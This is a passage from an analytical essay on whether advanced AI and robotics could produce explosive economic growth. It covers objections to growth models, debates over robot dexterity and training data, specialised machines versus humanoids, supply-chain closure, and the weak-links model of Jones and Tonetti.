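Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% a year and examine nine arguments against it. Six of them concern the path from capable AI to measured growth.

| Objection | Their reply | Would it prevent 30% growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will regulate AI | The gains are huge and AI gets cheaper to train; Britain's early bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers failed | Unlikely |
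| Land, energy or other fixed inputs will run short | Land and energy leave room for roughly a hundredfold rise in output | Unlikely |
| Automation will spread slowly | The last tasks to be automated add the most output, so growth would still surge near the end | Unlikely |
| AI will need human supervision because people cannot trust it | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks would have to be very hard to work around | Unlikely |
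| New ideas will be harder to find than expected | Copying AI workers could produce fast growth without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Revisions to GDP figures show no consistent bias | Unlikely |

The remaining three objections are that people will prefer goods made by humans, that earlier technologies such as computers did not cause explosive growth, and that physics sets limits. Erdil and Besiroglu think many such objections are not quantified or underestimate AI that could replace people at almost any task. Even so, they give widespread automation followed by explosive growth only about a 50% chance this century. They also warn against treating the objections as independent, since several depend on how easily one task can replace another.

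Slow automation seems the most serious of these for physical production. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that general-purpose robotics could be much harder than other kinds of AI. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow only about 12% a year. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, which would mean average growth of roughly 26–36% a year, close to their threshold.

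### Does fast growth rest on a knife edge?

The main theoretical objection to these models is that explosive growth follows trivially from an assumption that nobody has reason to believe. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes this argument in reply to Erdil and Besiroglu and to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report that judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. In the AK model, the exponent on capital is exactly one. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually falls back to whatever technology allows, while if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity.

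Hanson's variations on his model show how sensitive such models can be. In one where technology improves with production experience, lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. These differences in the human share are too small to measure in a real economy.

The essay also questions whether research will keep yielding returns at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, and predicts that they will drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. It argues that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy, since better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. These are good reasons to doubt acceleration but much weaker objections to the basic loop, which can run without new ideas as long as a second set of factories, mines and power plants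 produces about as much as the first.

The second set might produce less if it had to share an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. The next table shows how much that would matter in the earlier example (output of 0.6 per unit of capital, 8% depreciation and everything reinvested), assuming no improvement in technology. The fixed input's share is its exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function, so capital's exponent is one minus that share.

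| Share of the fixed input | Yearly growth of capital at the start | After capital has risen 32-fold | After capital has risen 1,024-fold | Capital when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the AK model) | 52% | 52% | 52% | Growth never stops |
| 5% | 52% | 42% | 34% | About 3 × 10^17 times the start |
| 20% | 52% | 22% | 7% | About 24,000 times the start |
| 65% (labour today) | 52% | Already stopped | Already stopped | 22 times the start |

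The knife-edge condition is a real constraint if growth has to last forever, but over ten doublings, missing it slightly slows growth only gradually. A fixed input with a 5% share raises the time for all ten doublings from 13 years to about 16. With a 20% share, growth would fade much sooner, though capital would still have risen more than thirtyfold first. A fixed input slows growth more when less output is reinvested. At a 30% reinvestment rate, a fixed share of 5% would cut growth from 10% to under 5% over the same thousandfold rise in capital.

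Better technology can keep growth going after that. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed input's share. Technology that improves by 1% a year would support 20% annual growth if the share were 5%, but only 5% if the share were 20%.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay allows for a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic" but doubts that growth would ever stay at 30%, so much of the dispute is about how long the speed-up would last. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, half their 30% threshold. The essay replies that China was catching up from a low base, and that accelerating a car from 60 to 600 miles per hour is far more dangerous than getting it to 60. This reply is a fair warning about laws and institutions but a weaker argument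 about production, because the first doublings of an industrial explosion would resemble catch-up growth, with robots building more of the machines that engineers already know how to make.

### What could run short besides workers

Land and natural resources are the obvious candidates. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5% and see no clear rise. Physical measures also suggest there is room to grow. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, leaving enough for six doublings. Energy use could double ten times by their figures, or about thirteen times by MacAskill and Moorhouse's, before it matched the sunlight reaching the planet. Land would run out first, after about six years at one doubling a year or about sixteen at 30% annual growth. But land is probably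 the softer limit, since factories can be built in deserts or with several floors.

Efficiency gains would postpone the energy limit only a little. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors turn around 90% of their energy into useful work and that the best solar panels convert more than 40% of sunlight. A perfect motor would save about a tenth of the electricity, and a perfect panel would produce at most two and a half times as much as today's best.

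There could also be a limit that nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance of this. Economic growth has become about thirty times faster since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck has appeared, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth becomes ten times faster again. Their own estimate is lower, partly because land, energy and capital seem to leave enough room for that growth. The 40% is based on a single past case, so it is little more than a general reason to expect surprises.

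Resources could become important to growth even though their share of income is small today. The table above assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the supply of resources could not grow, a 5% share would cap output at 20 times its starting level, a little over four doublings. At 0.8, the cap would be 160,000 times the starting level. But the supply of most resources can grow, since robots could dig mines and build solar panels. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals are spread throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy they should not block growth permanently.

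Rapid growth makes the problem harder. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of this elasticity are often far below one over short periods and rise considerably over longer ones, as people find substitutes. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* discussed replacing copper in motors with aluminium, which makes the motors about 1.3 times larger. They also discussed making oil from coal or natural gas, since oil supplies could not support an economy ten times the size of today's. Both substitutions work, but they require new designs and new plants, and an economy that doubled every year would have only three or four years to make these changes before it was ten times larger.

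## Whether capable AI would quickly give robots skilled hands

Growth models assume robots that can do people's physical work. Today's robots can do only part of it, and much of the rest, such as threading a cable through a car door or freeing a jammed part, takes skilled hands. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate whether humanoid robots are of little use today because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". Cotra leans towards brains. If she is right, AGI would fix most of the problem soon after it arrived. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, in which case robots could lag years behind AGI.

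### Control as the missing part

Binder thinks the main thing robots lack is a capable controller, and that AGI would supply one. In Binder's view, an AI that could do every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, would already have learned real-time control.

People already do skilled work through machines, which suggests that the machines are good enough for it. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robotic arms. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense.

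Even a crude hand can do a lot if it is controlled well. Binder's example is the split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers moved by a cable. It has no sense of touch, yet amputees have farmed and welded with it. According to a podcast by the software company Red Hat, D. W. Dorrance invented the hook in 1912 after losing his right hand in a sawmill, and went back to work wearing it.

These examples show that simple hardware can do many skilled jobs, but not that it can do them at a competitive speed. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be there in person, so ordinary hands were presumably faster or cheaper everywhere else. A robot with two crude grippers also lacks the normal hand and the bodily sense of weight and resistance that a person with one hook usually has.

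Whether AGI that can do remote jobs could also control robots depends on which jobs count. If they include flying drones and operating surgical robots, AGI can control machines by definition, but it will probably arrive later. If only office work counts, AGI might not be able to control machines, because tasks like designing a gearbox don't require reacting within a tenth of a second. AI could therefore take over most office work while robots remain clumsy.

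In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect this. He observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers than one-year-olds at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. Progress since then fits the pattern. AI now proves long-standing open problems in mathematics, but in September 2026 one of the most advanced humanoids took over five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's Chinese report *Figure新模型来了* (2026). Still, Moravec's observation is about the order in which skills arrive, not how long the gap between them lasts. Binder points out that the methods that worked for language and vision are now working for manipulation too.

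### Touch as the missing part

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. His companies have made Roomba vacuum cleaners and thousands of factory robots. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

Brooks's main argument is that robots will need better touch sensors than any laboratory has yet built. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fails repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

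But she does light the match, which suggests that losing touch makes this kind of work slower but not impossible. Robots can make up for some slowness by working longer hours. A robot working all 168 hours of the week at a quarter of human speed could do about as much as a person who works 40. At that speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would take nearly six months to earn back its price instead of six weeks. When a reader raised the point about working hours, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed. He thinks robots trained with current methods will not learn such tasks at all.

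Brooks attributes this to missing data. Before AI learned to recognise speech and images, engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Brooks criticises the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla for relying on video of people's hands, which shows movements but not forces. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on the weaknesses of typical robot demonstrations, including no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers and a precision of about 1–3 centimetres. A robot can fold towels and T-shirts despite these weaknesses, so one that folds laundry well may still be unable to button a shirt.

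One reader replied that sceptics had also expected machines to need experience of the world before they could master language, but that language models had mastered it without that experience. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory jobs require. He added that people without arms also lead full lives, but could not do factory work unless someone restructured the jobs.

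This answer is a good reply to companies that promise a humanoid able to replace any worker without changes to the workplace, but Binder doesn't promise that. He expects machines of many shapes, some with tools fixed to their arms, and factories that no longer require hands. Brooks also expects plenty of robots with wheels, grippers and extra sensors within fifteen years. The two disagree mainly about how much work needs human-like hands and how soon robots could do that work.

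Brooks also accepts that other sensors might help. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and similar signals, he said he was objecting only to training with ordinary cameras. Developers have begun to collect data that cameras don't capture. A group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand attached in parallel, so that the wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels forces from its joints. DROIDS!'s *How Prosthetic Hands Are Teaching Factory Robots to Grasp* describes the robot maker ABB's plan to gather touch and grip data from people who use prosthetic hands in daily life. Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticises, has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips. The lack of touch data therefore seems a better reason to expect delay than to expect that robots will never become dexterous.

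Other sceptics blame the robots' AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that no humanoid company had any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Although LeCun was criticising current robot AI, his point supports Binder's diagnosis. If robots are useless because they lack intelligence, AGI would help them a great deal.

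### How robots learn to move

Most of the leading systems are vision-language-action models. Developers typically start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web text and pictures to answer questions about images, and extend it to output motor commands. The resulting model takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the towel". It outputs the next short stretch of movement, then repeats the process with new images.

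A robot can take a second to understand an instruction, but it has to react faster than that to catch a slipping cup. Figure's *Helix* therefore splits the work between a slower part that interprets the scene and a faster part that sends motor commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that adds a layer for balance and gives the faster part signals from the new fingertip sensors and from cameras in the palms.

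Developers get the training data in several ways:

- **Teleoperation.** A person steers the robot through a task of 10–30 seconds, often hundreds of times. The data fit the robot exactly but are slow to collect.
- **Human video.** People record themselves at work. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned from such video alone to find its way through cluttered homes on spoken command. It did not learn to use its hands this way.
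- **Simulation.** Figure trained its balance layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Simulation works less well for soft materials and friction, which matter more to hands than to legs.
- **Practice.** The robot tries a task and learns from the outcome. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has used this method to raise both success rates and speed on real tasks.

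Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. The Berkeley roboticist interviewed in *Ken Goldberg* (2025) calls this the "robot data gap". One of Brooks's readers guessed that filling it by hand would take a century and trillions of dollars. A year later, Figure was adding about 35 minutes of recorded human activity every second to a collection called Index, the output of 2,100 people recording nonstop, according to *Figure租了30套房*, a Chinese report by 腾讯科技. The lack of touch data in such recordings may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data.

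A smarter AI could also make better use of the motor skills a robot already has. BusinessGhana describes an early experiment in which Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 operated an air fryer successfully only 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, the success rate rose to 95%, so the model already had the motor skills it needed. AGI could do this kind of coaching for every robot at once, which is some of the best evidence for Binder's view. However, rewording the instructions wouldn't give a robot a skill that its training never covered.

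### Can robots do the task at all?

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of a robot's skill. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene that avoids whatever the robot cannot do. Trials with a fixed scoring rule are more informative, particularly in places the robot has never seen. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity.

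Figure ran the largest such trial in September 2026, using its Helix 2.5 model. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere, without data from the test homes or the objects in them. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%.

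Figure also tested a second model that had the same design and the same training on the three tasks, but had not first learned from the Index recordings. It succeeded in 9% of trials, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. Results improved predictably with more recordings, as they do for language models with more text. However, unlike its predecessor, Helix 2.5 did not start from a vision-language model. The gain came from data about human movement, so it shows that such data help, but is little evidence of whether general intelligence alone would produce dexterity.

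Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable household work. The tasks were also fairly forgiving, because toys, bedding and towels are the sort of objects that Holson thinks a robot can handle without a sense of touch. The trial is therefore strong evidence that robots can use familiar skills in new homes, but it only weakly challenges Brooks's view of fine handwork.

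Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model matches specialised versions of its predecessor at a range of tasks, which according to The Decoder include folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The model also shows first signs of combining old skills to do new things. In one test, it controlled a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, about the same as experienced human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

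This comparison separates control from hardware better than the others because the person and the AI used the same arms. On this task, the AI matched a skilled person who was new to the machine. People would presumably improve with practice, so 80% is not the arms' limit.

Results elsewhere are weaker. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, the original π0.5 scores 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark, and a compressed version from another company reaches 30.8%. According to MIT Technology Review, systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail outside their training data. So robots can now do many tasks, but they still depend heavily on having practised similar ones.

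Customising a robot for one task has become much quicker. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers record demonstrations, train the model and use its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, took four days to train the robot this way to remove rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. This task is a very small part of the loop in which robots make robots. Automating the hundreds of thousands of tasks in a supply chain would be a vast job if each took a team of people four days, but AGI could run the same procedure without the team.

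### Can they do it reliably enough for a factory?

A success rate of 56% or 80% would be far too low for most production lines. Commercial deployments do better, but on narrower tasks. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry where a robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse where another packed 165 items an hour. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence saw success rates and speed rise with each new model, but still has a team that steps in remotely.

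If robots need help 8% of the time, one person could in principle look after about twelve of them. By Binder's reasoning about partial automation, output could then grow roughly twelvefold before labour ran short again, since robots would still need human help to build more robots.

The last few percentage points matter a great deal in a factory. The table assumes a robot that handles 165 items an hour.

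| Success rate per item | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 6 hours |
| 99.99% | 2.5 days |

Brooks expects progress down this table to be slow. His rule of thumb, reported in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine, such as 99.99%. Lee gives the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

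Cotra uses self-driving cars to make the opposite point. Cars already worked well with human drivers, so the delay came from developing the AI to drive them. I see no conflict between the two lessons, because control was the missing part and it still took many years to make reliable.

 It is unclear whether the same delay would apply after AGI, since Brooks's rule describes technology that human engineers developed with much weaker AI.

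Intelligence can also raise reliability directly, by letting a robot notice a failed grasp and try again. An 80% success rate per attempt becomes 99.2% after three attempts if the failures are independent and nothing breaks. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. Retrying works for toys and parcels, but not when the first mistake ruins the part, as with a scratched lens or a stripped thread.

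### Do the hands last long enough?

Better control helps least with wear. A hand that packs 165 items an hour around the clock closes about 1.4 million times a year. Simple two-finger grippers can withstand industrial use, and they remain the most common robot hand sixty years after engineers developed them. But *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* notes that they struggle with door handles, tools designed for people, and long, thin objects.

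Hands with jointed fingers can do more, but they break more easily. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Newman finds that some robot hands match or exceed the human hand on a single measure, such as the number of ways the joints can move, but that none match its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use.

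The demonstrations are still impressive. Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* describes a hand from the company Genesis AI that cracks eggs, wraps tape around wires and solves a Rubik's cube at normal speed. But it also quotes Tyler Habowski, co-founder of a rival hand maker, as saying, "There are literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work." Boston Dynamics has chosen a simpler hand for its humanoid Atlas, with three fingers, one of which works as a thumb. One of the company's directors says in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that the robot can grasp almost anything the team gives it.

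Lee considers durability as serious a problem as dexterity. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would not be worth buying. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are simpler machines, seemed to work well six years ago and looked ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't done so. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

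Robot hands don't have to last as long as human ones, however. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock saves about $5,000 a week. Hands that cost $5,000 would use up all of that saving if they wore out in a week, but only a tenth of it if they lasted ten weeks. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely slow a fully automated economy, so hands that need frequent replacement might be tolerable as long as robots could make and fit the new ones. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them.

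Testing doesn't have to take years either. At one grasp per second, a hand on a test rig could make a year's worth of grasps (1.4 million) in 17 days, although the test would miss damage from dust, heat and age. Poor durability therefore seems more likely to raise costs and delay the start of an industrial explosion than to prevent one.

### What would settle the dispute

The clearest test would extend the T-shirt comparison to harder work. Researchers would give a robot to a skilled human operator with time to practise, then give the same robot to an AI that can already do most remote jobs.

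| Human operator | General AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Control was the missing part, and general AI supplies it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Dexterity does not follow from general ability |
| Fails | Succeeds | The AI uses the hardware better than a person can through remote controls |
| Fails | Fails | The hands or sensors are probably not good enough |

Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* lists several tasks that factories still leave mostly to people, such as sewing, assembling the wiring for cars, grinding excess metal off castings and welding inside ships' hulls. Wiring would be a particularly good test because the cables bend unpredictably and the layouts are complex. If a general AI could learn to wire an unfamiliar car within days, at a useful speed and with few errors, Brooks's case would be much weaker. Binder's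 case would be much weaker if AI had taken over most remote work but still needed years of special data for each such task.

If both the person and the AI failed, it would still be unclear why the hardware fell short. Cotra would want to know whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, engineers already know how to make one, and producing more of them could lower the price. If nobody could build one at any price, AGI would have to invent it first.

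## Which machines and supply chains must be automated for the loop to close

Clumsy robot hands would matter less if machines without hands did most physical work. Eric Drexler, who proposed the molecular factories described earlier, objects to the common picture of humanoids building humanoids in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*. He finds humanoids costly, clumsy and slow, and notes that simpler machines, seldom called robots, already make most of the motions in a factory. He expects machines to make more machines with very little human labour, but thinks most of them will be special-purpose and designed by AI.

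### Humanoids or special-purpose machines

Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots that each build whole products, or line up 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion and pass the product on. If every machine makes one motion a second, both setups finish one product a second. But Drexler supposes that a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The line then makes ten times as many products with equipment that costs a hundredth as much, so each dollar of equipment yields 1,000 times the output.

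This advantage depends on how many products the factory needs. If a robot costs $30,000, as in Binder's example, each device costs $300 and the whole line $300,000. Running nonstop, the line makes about 315 million products a year. That suits screws or battery cells, but most parts aren't needed in such numbers. For the same $300,000, the factory could buy ten robots, which would make about 315,000 products a year. If it needs fewer products than that, robots are cheaper, because the line would finish the year's work within nine hours and be idle the rest of the time.

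Design costs favour robots further. If each device cost $10,000 to engineer, the line would cost about $10 million more, and robots would remain cheaper up to about 11 million products a year. Drexler expects AI to remove much of this cost by designing each machine so that existing computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could make its parts. The finished machine would then produce goods in bulk. If demand grew enough, factories could mass-produce the production machines too.

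Drexler gives an early example from a BBC report on a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The arm that moves the pieces would have pushed the price to around $40,000, and the company says using AI to help with the engineering cut the cost to $1,000. Nobody has published how much of that saving came from AI and how much from ordinary redesign, so this example is weak evidence.

Drexler also considers one-off work, such as assembling unique parts into a new production line, the hardest to automate but the least important, because it is rare. Such work is rare when industry grows slowly. But if the stock of machines doubles every year, at least half of them are less than a year old, and someone has to build and install them all. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder computes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared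 with 6% in the United States today. Drexler allows for people doing some of this work, but an industrial explosion could not rely on them for long. Robots that can adapt to unfamiliar jobs therefore seem more important than he suggests.

The case for humanoids is strongest in existing factories. Policy Gradients points out that conveyor belts run at hand height and that stairs and walkways suit human bodies, so a humanoid could take over a workstation without much rebuilding. Installing and setting up an ordinary industrial robot costs more than the robot itself, because every part has to arrive in the same place at the same angle. Recordings of people at work are also easier to use for training a robot with a similar body.

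But Policy Gradients expects this advantage to be temporary, and compares humanoids to the first electric motors in factories. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the tall buildings, which had been laid out to keep every machine near a central engine. Productivity rose only slightly until engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Humanoids are unsuitable for some jobs from the start, such as lifting two tonnes or moving silicon wafers without contaminating them.

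These views fit together as a sequence. Humanoids and other general-purpose robots could staff existing factories and build the specialised lines that later replace them. But specialised machines make it harder for the system to reproduce itself, because it must be able to make each new type of machine. A general-purpose robot costs more per motion, but the same design can do thousands of small tasks that specialised machines don't cover.

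### What robots do in robot factories now

Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji where its robots assemble more FANUC robots around the clock. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the AI researcher Toby Walsh writes that the plant operates without lights, heating or human supervision. Policy Gradients instead describes "minimal human supervision" at the plant and in the phone factories of the Chinese company Xiaomi. The robots in these plants repeat nearly identical motions, and people have to reprogram them whenever the production process changes.

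The more cautious description is easier to believe, and even Walsh's covers only assembly. FANUC still buys chips, metals and other inputs from outside, and it has long bought precision gears for its robots' joints from a specialist supplier. People also design the new models. FANUC's robots have assembled robots for a quarter of a century without setting off explosive growth, as one would expect if assembly is only a small part of the work.

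Figure announced a similar aim in 2025 for BotQ, its own factory. It planned to have humanoids carry material between production lines and help assemble parts of new humanoids, alongside human workers and conventional machines. On a smaller scale, Almond's robot smooths spacers for its own assembly. In both cases robots take over individual steps, but the companies still depend on suppliers for parts such as chips.

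Chip plants may be closer to full automation than robot plants. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung plant in the United States, machines in the most advanced plants do everything except maintain and repair the equipment. As in FANUC's plant, people still handle breakdowns and changes.

A fully automated robot factory would be only a small part of the loop. The table lists the largest sectors in Binder's fastest-growing economy and the two new sectors that supply robots and computing.

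| Sector | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because they are based on today's prices, but their order of magnitude matters. Robot manufacturing is about one seventieth of the output, so most of the automation would have to happen on building sites, in machine shops and in metalworks.

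### Closure and the cost of a small gap

A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and work that it supplies itself. A NASA study group used the idea in 1980 when it designed the self-copying Moon factory mentioned earlier. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself. The group estimated that the factory could supply 90–96% of what it needed. Earth would send the rest, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

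At 96% closure, each copy would need four tonnes from Earth. Shipments would have to double as often as the factories did, so growing from one factory to 1,024 would take about 4,100 tonnes, half of it for the last doubling.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer first built in the 2000s, is a working machine, but it falls much further short of closure. Early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Their owners had to buy the motors, steel rods and electronics and assemble the printer by hand. The printed parts were the easy ones, made of plastic, so counting parts made the printer look closer to reproducing itself than it was. Measuring closure by weight can mislead in the same way, because chips are hard to make but weigh almost nothing.

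Still, motors were cheap and plentiful, so hobbyists could build as many printers as they liked. A gap in closure limits growth only once the system is large compared with its outside suppliers. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, including $1,500 (5%) for bearings that only a human-run industry can make. That industry can supply bearings for a million robots a year, and its output grows by 3% a year. Robot factories start at 50,000 robots a year and, with enough bearings, could double their output annually.

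| Year | Robots per year if output kept doubling | Robots per year that the bearings allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1.00 million |
| 4 | 800,000 | 1.13 million |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 1.16 million |
| 10 | 51 million | 1.34 million |
| 15 | 1.6 billion | 1.56 million |

The supply of bearings doesn't limit robot output for the first four years. Bearings run short in the fifth, and output then grows by only 3% a year, even though machines supply 95% of every robot. By year 15, output is about a thousandth of what it would have been with complete closure.

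The factories' maximum output equals the value of outside supply divided by the missing share. Halving the missing share from 5% to 2.5% therefore allows one more doubling of output, which takes about a year, and cutting it from 5% to 1% allows a little over two. For output to keep doubling, the factories have to eliminate the missing share, or outside supply has to grow as fast as their output.

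The weak point of this example is the 3%. If bearings ran short, their price would rise. Robot makers could afford to pay more, since doubling the price would make each robot only 5% more expensive, and the higher price would give the bearing industry a strong incentive to expand. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes this argument about electricity for data centres. Power generation is about 7% of a data centre's cost, so companies might be willing to pay twice as much to get it sooner. Engineers could also redesign the robot to use fewer bearings. A small gap in closure would therefore stop the boom only if robot makers could not quickly buy more of the missing input or a substitute.

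### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite because the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, hold it back. Examples in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) include the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for making computer chips.

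How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. They estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. If AI made that work unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth.

In the full model, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, later productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Most of that growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones.

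They then run the model forward with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | Like private business so far | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

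Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but it does show growth accelerating without limit. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. With the private-business figures, the growth rates in the two cases take about 75 years to become noticeably different.

The model is a good warning against assuming that spectacular AI in some areas must produce spectacular growth everywhere, but its forecasts are much less certain. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti projected in their January 2026 draft that output would be 19% above its old trend by 2060, but in their March draft they projected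 13%. In the January draft, a single 25% improvement in research productivity raised the projected gain over trend by 2040 from 4% to 22%.

Critics mainly object to using past automation as a guide to AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects to the assumption that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, since real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment. An industrial explosion would need the same change for physical work.

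In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor accepts that growth will have weak links but expects few of them to involve human labour after about 2030. The elasticity would then matter little. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of what seems to be a later draft by Jones and Tonetti. The forecast depends on robots matching typical workers by around 2030, which the post supports mostly by extending trends in cognitive tasks to physical ones. That timeline looks optimistic given how robots perform outside their training.

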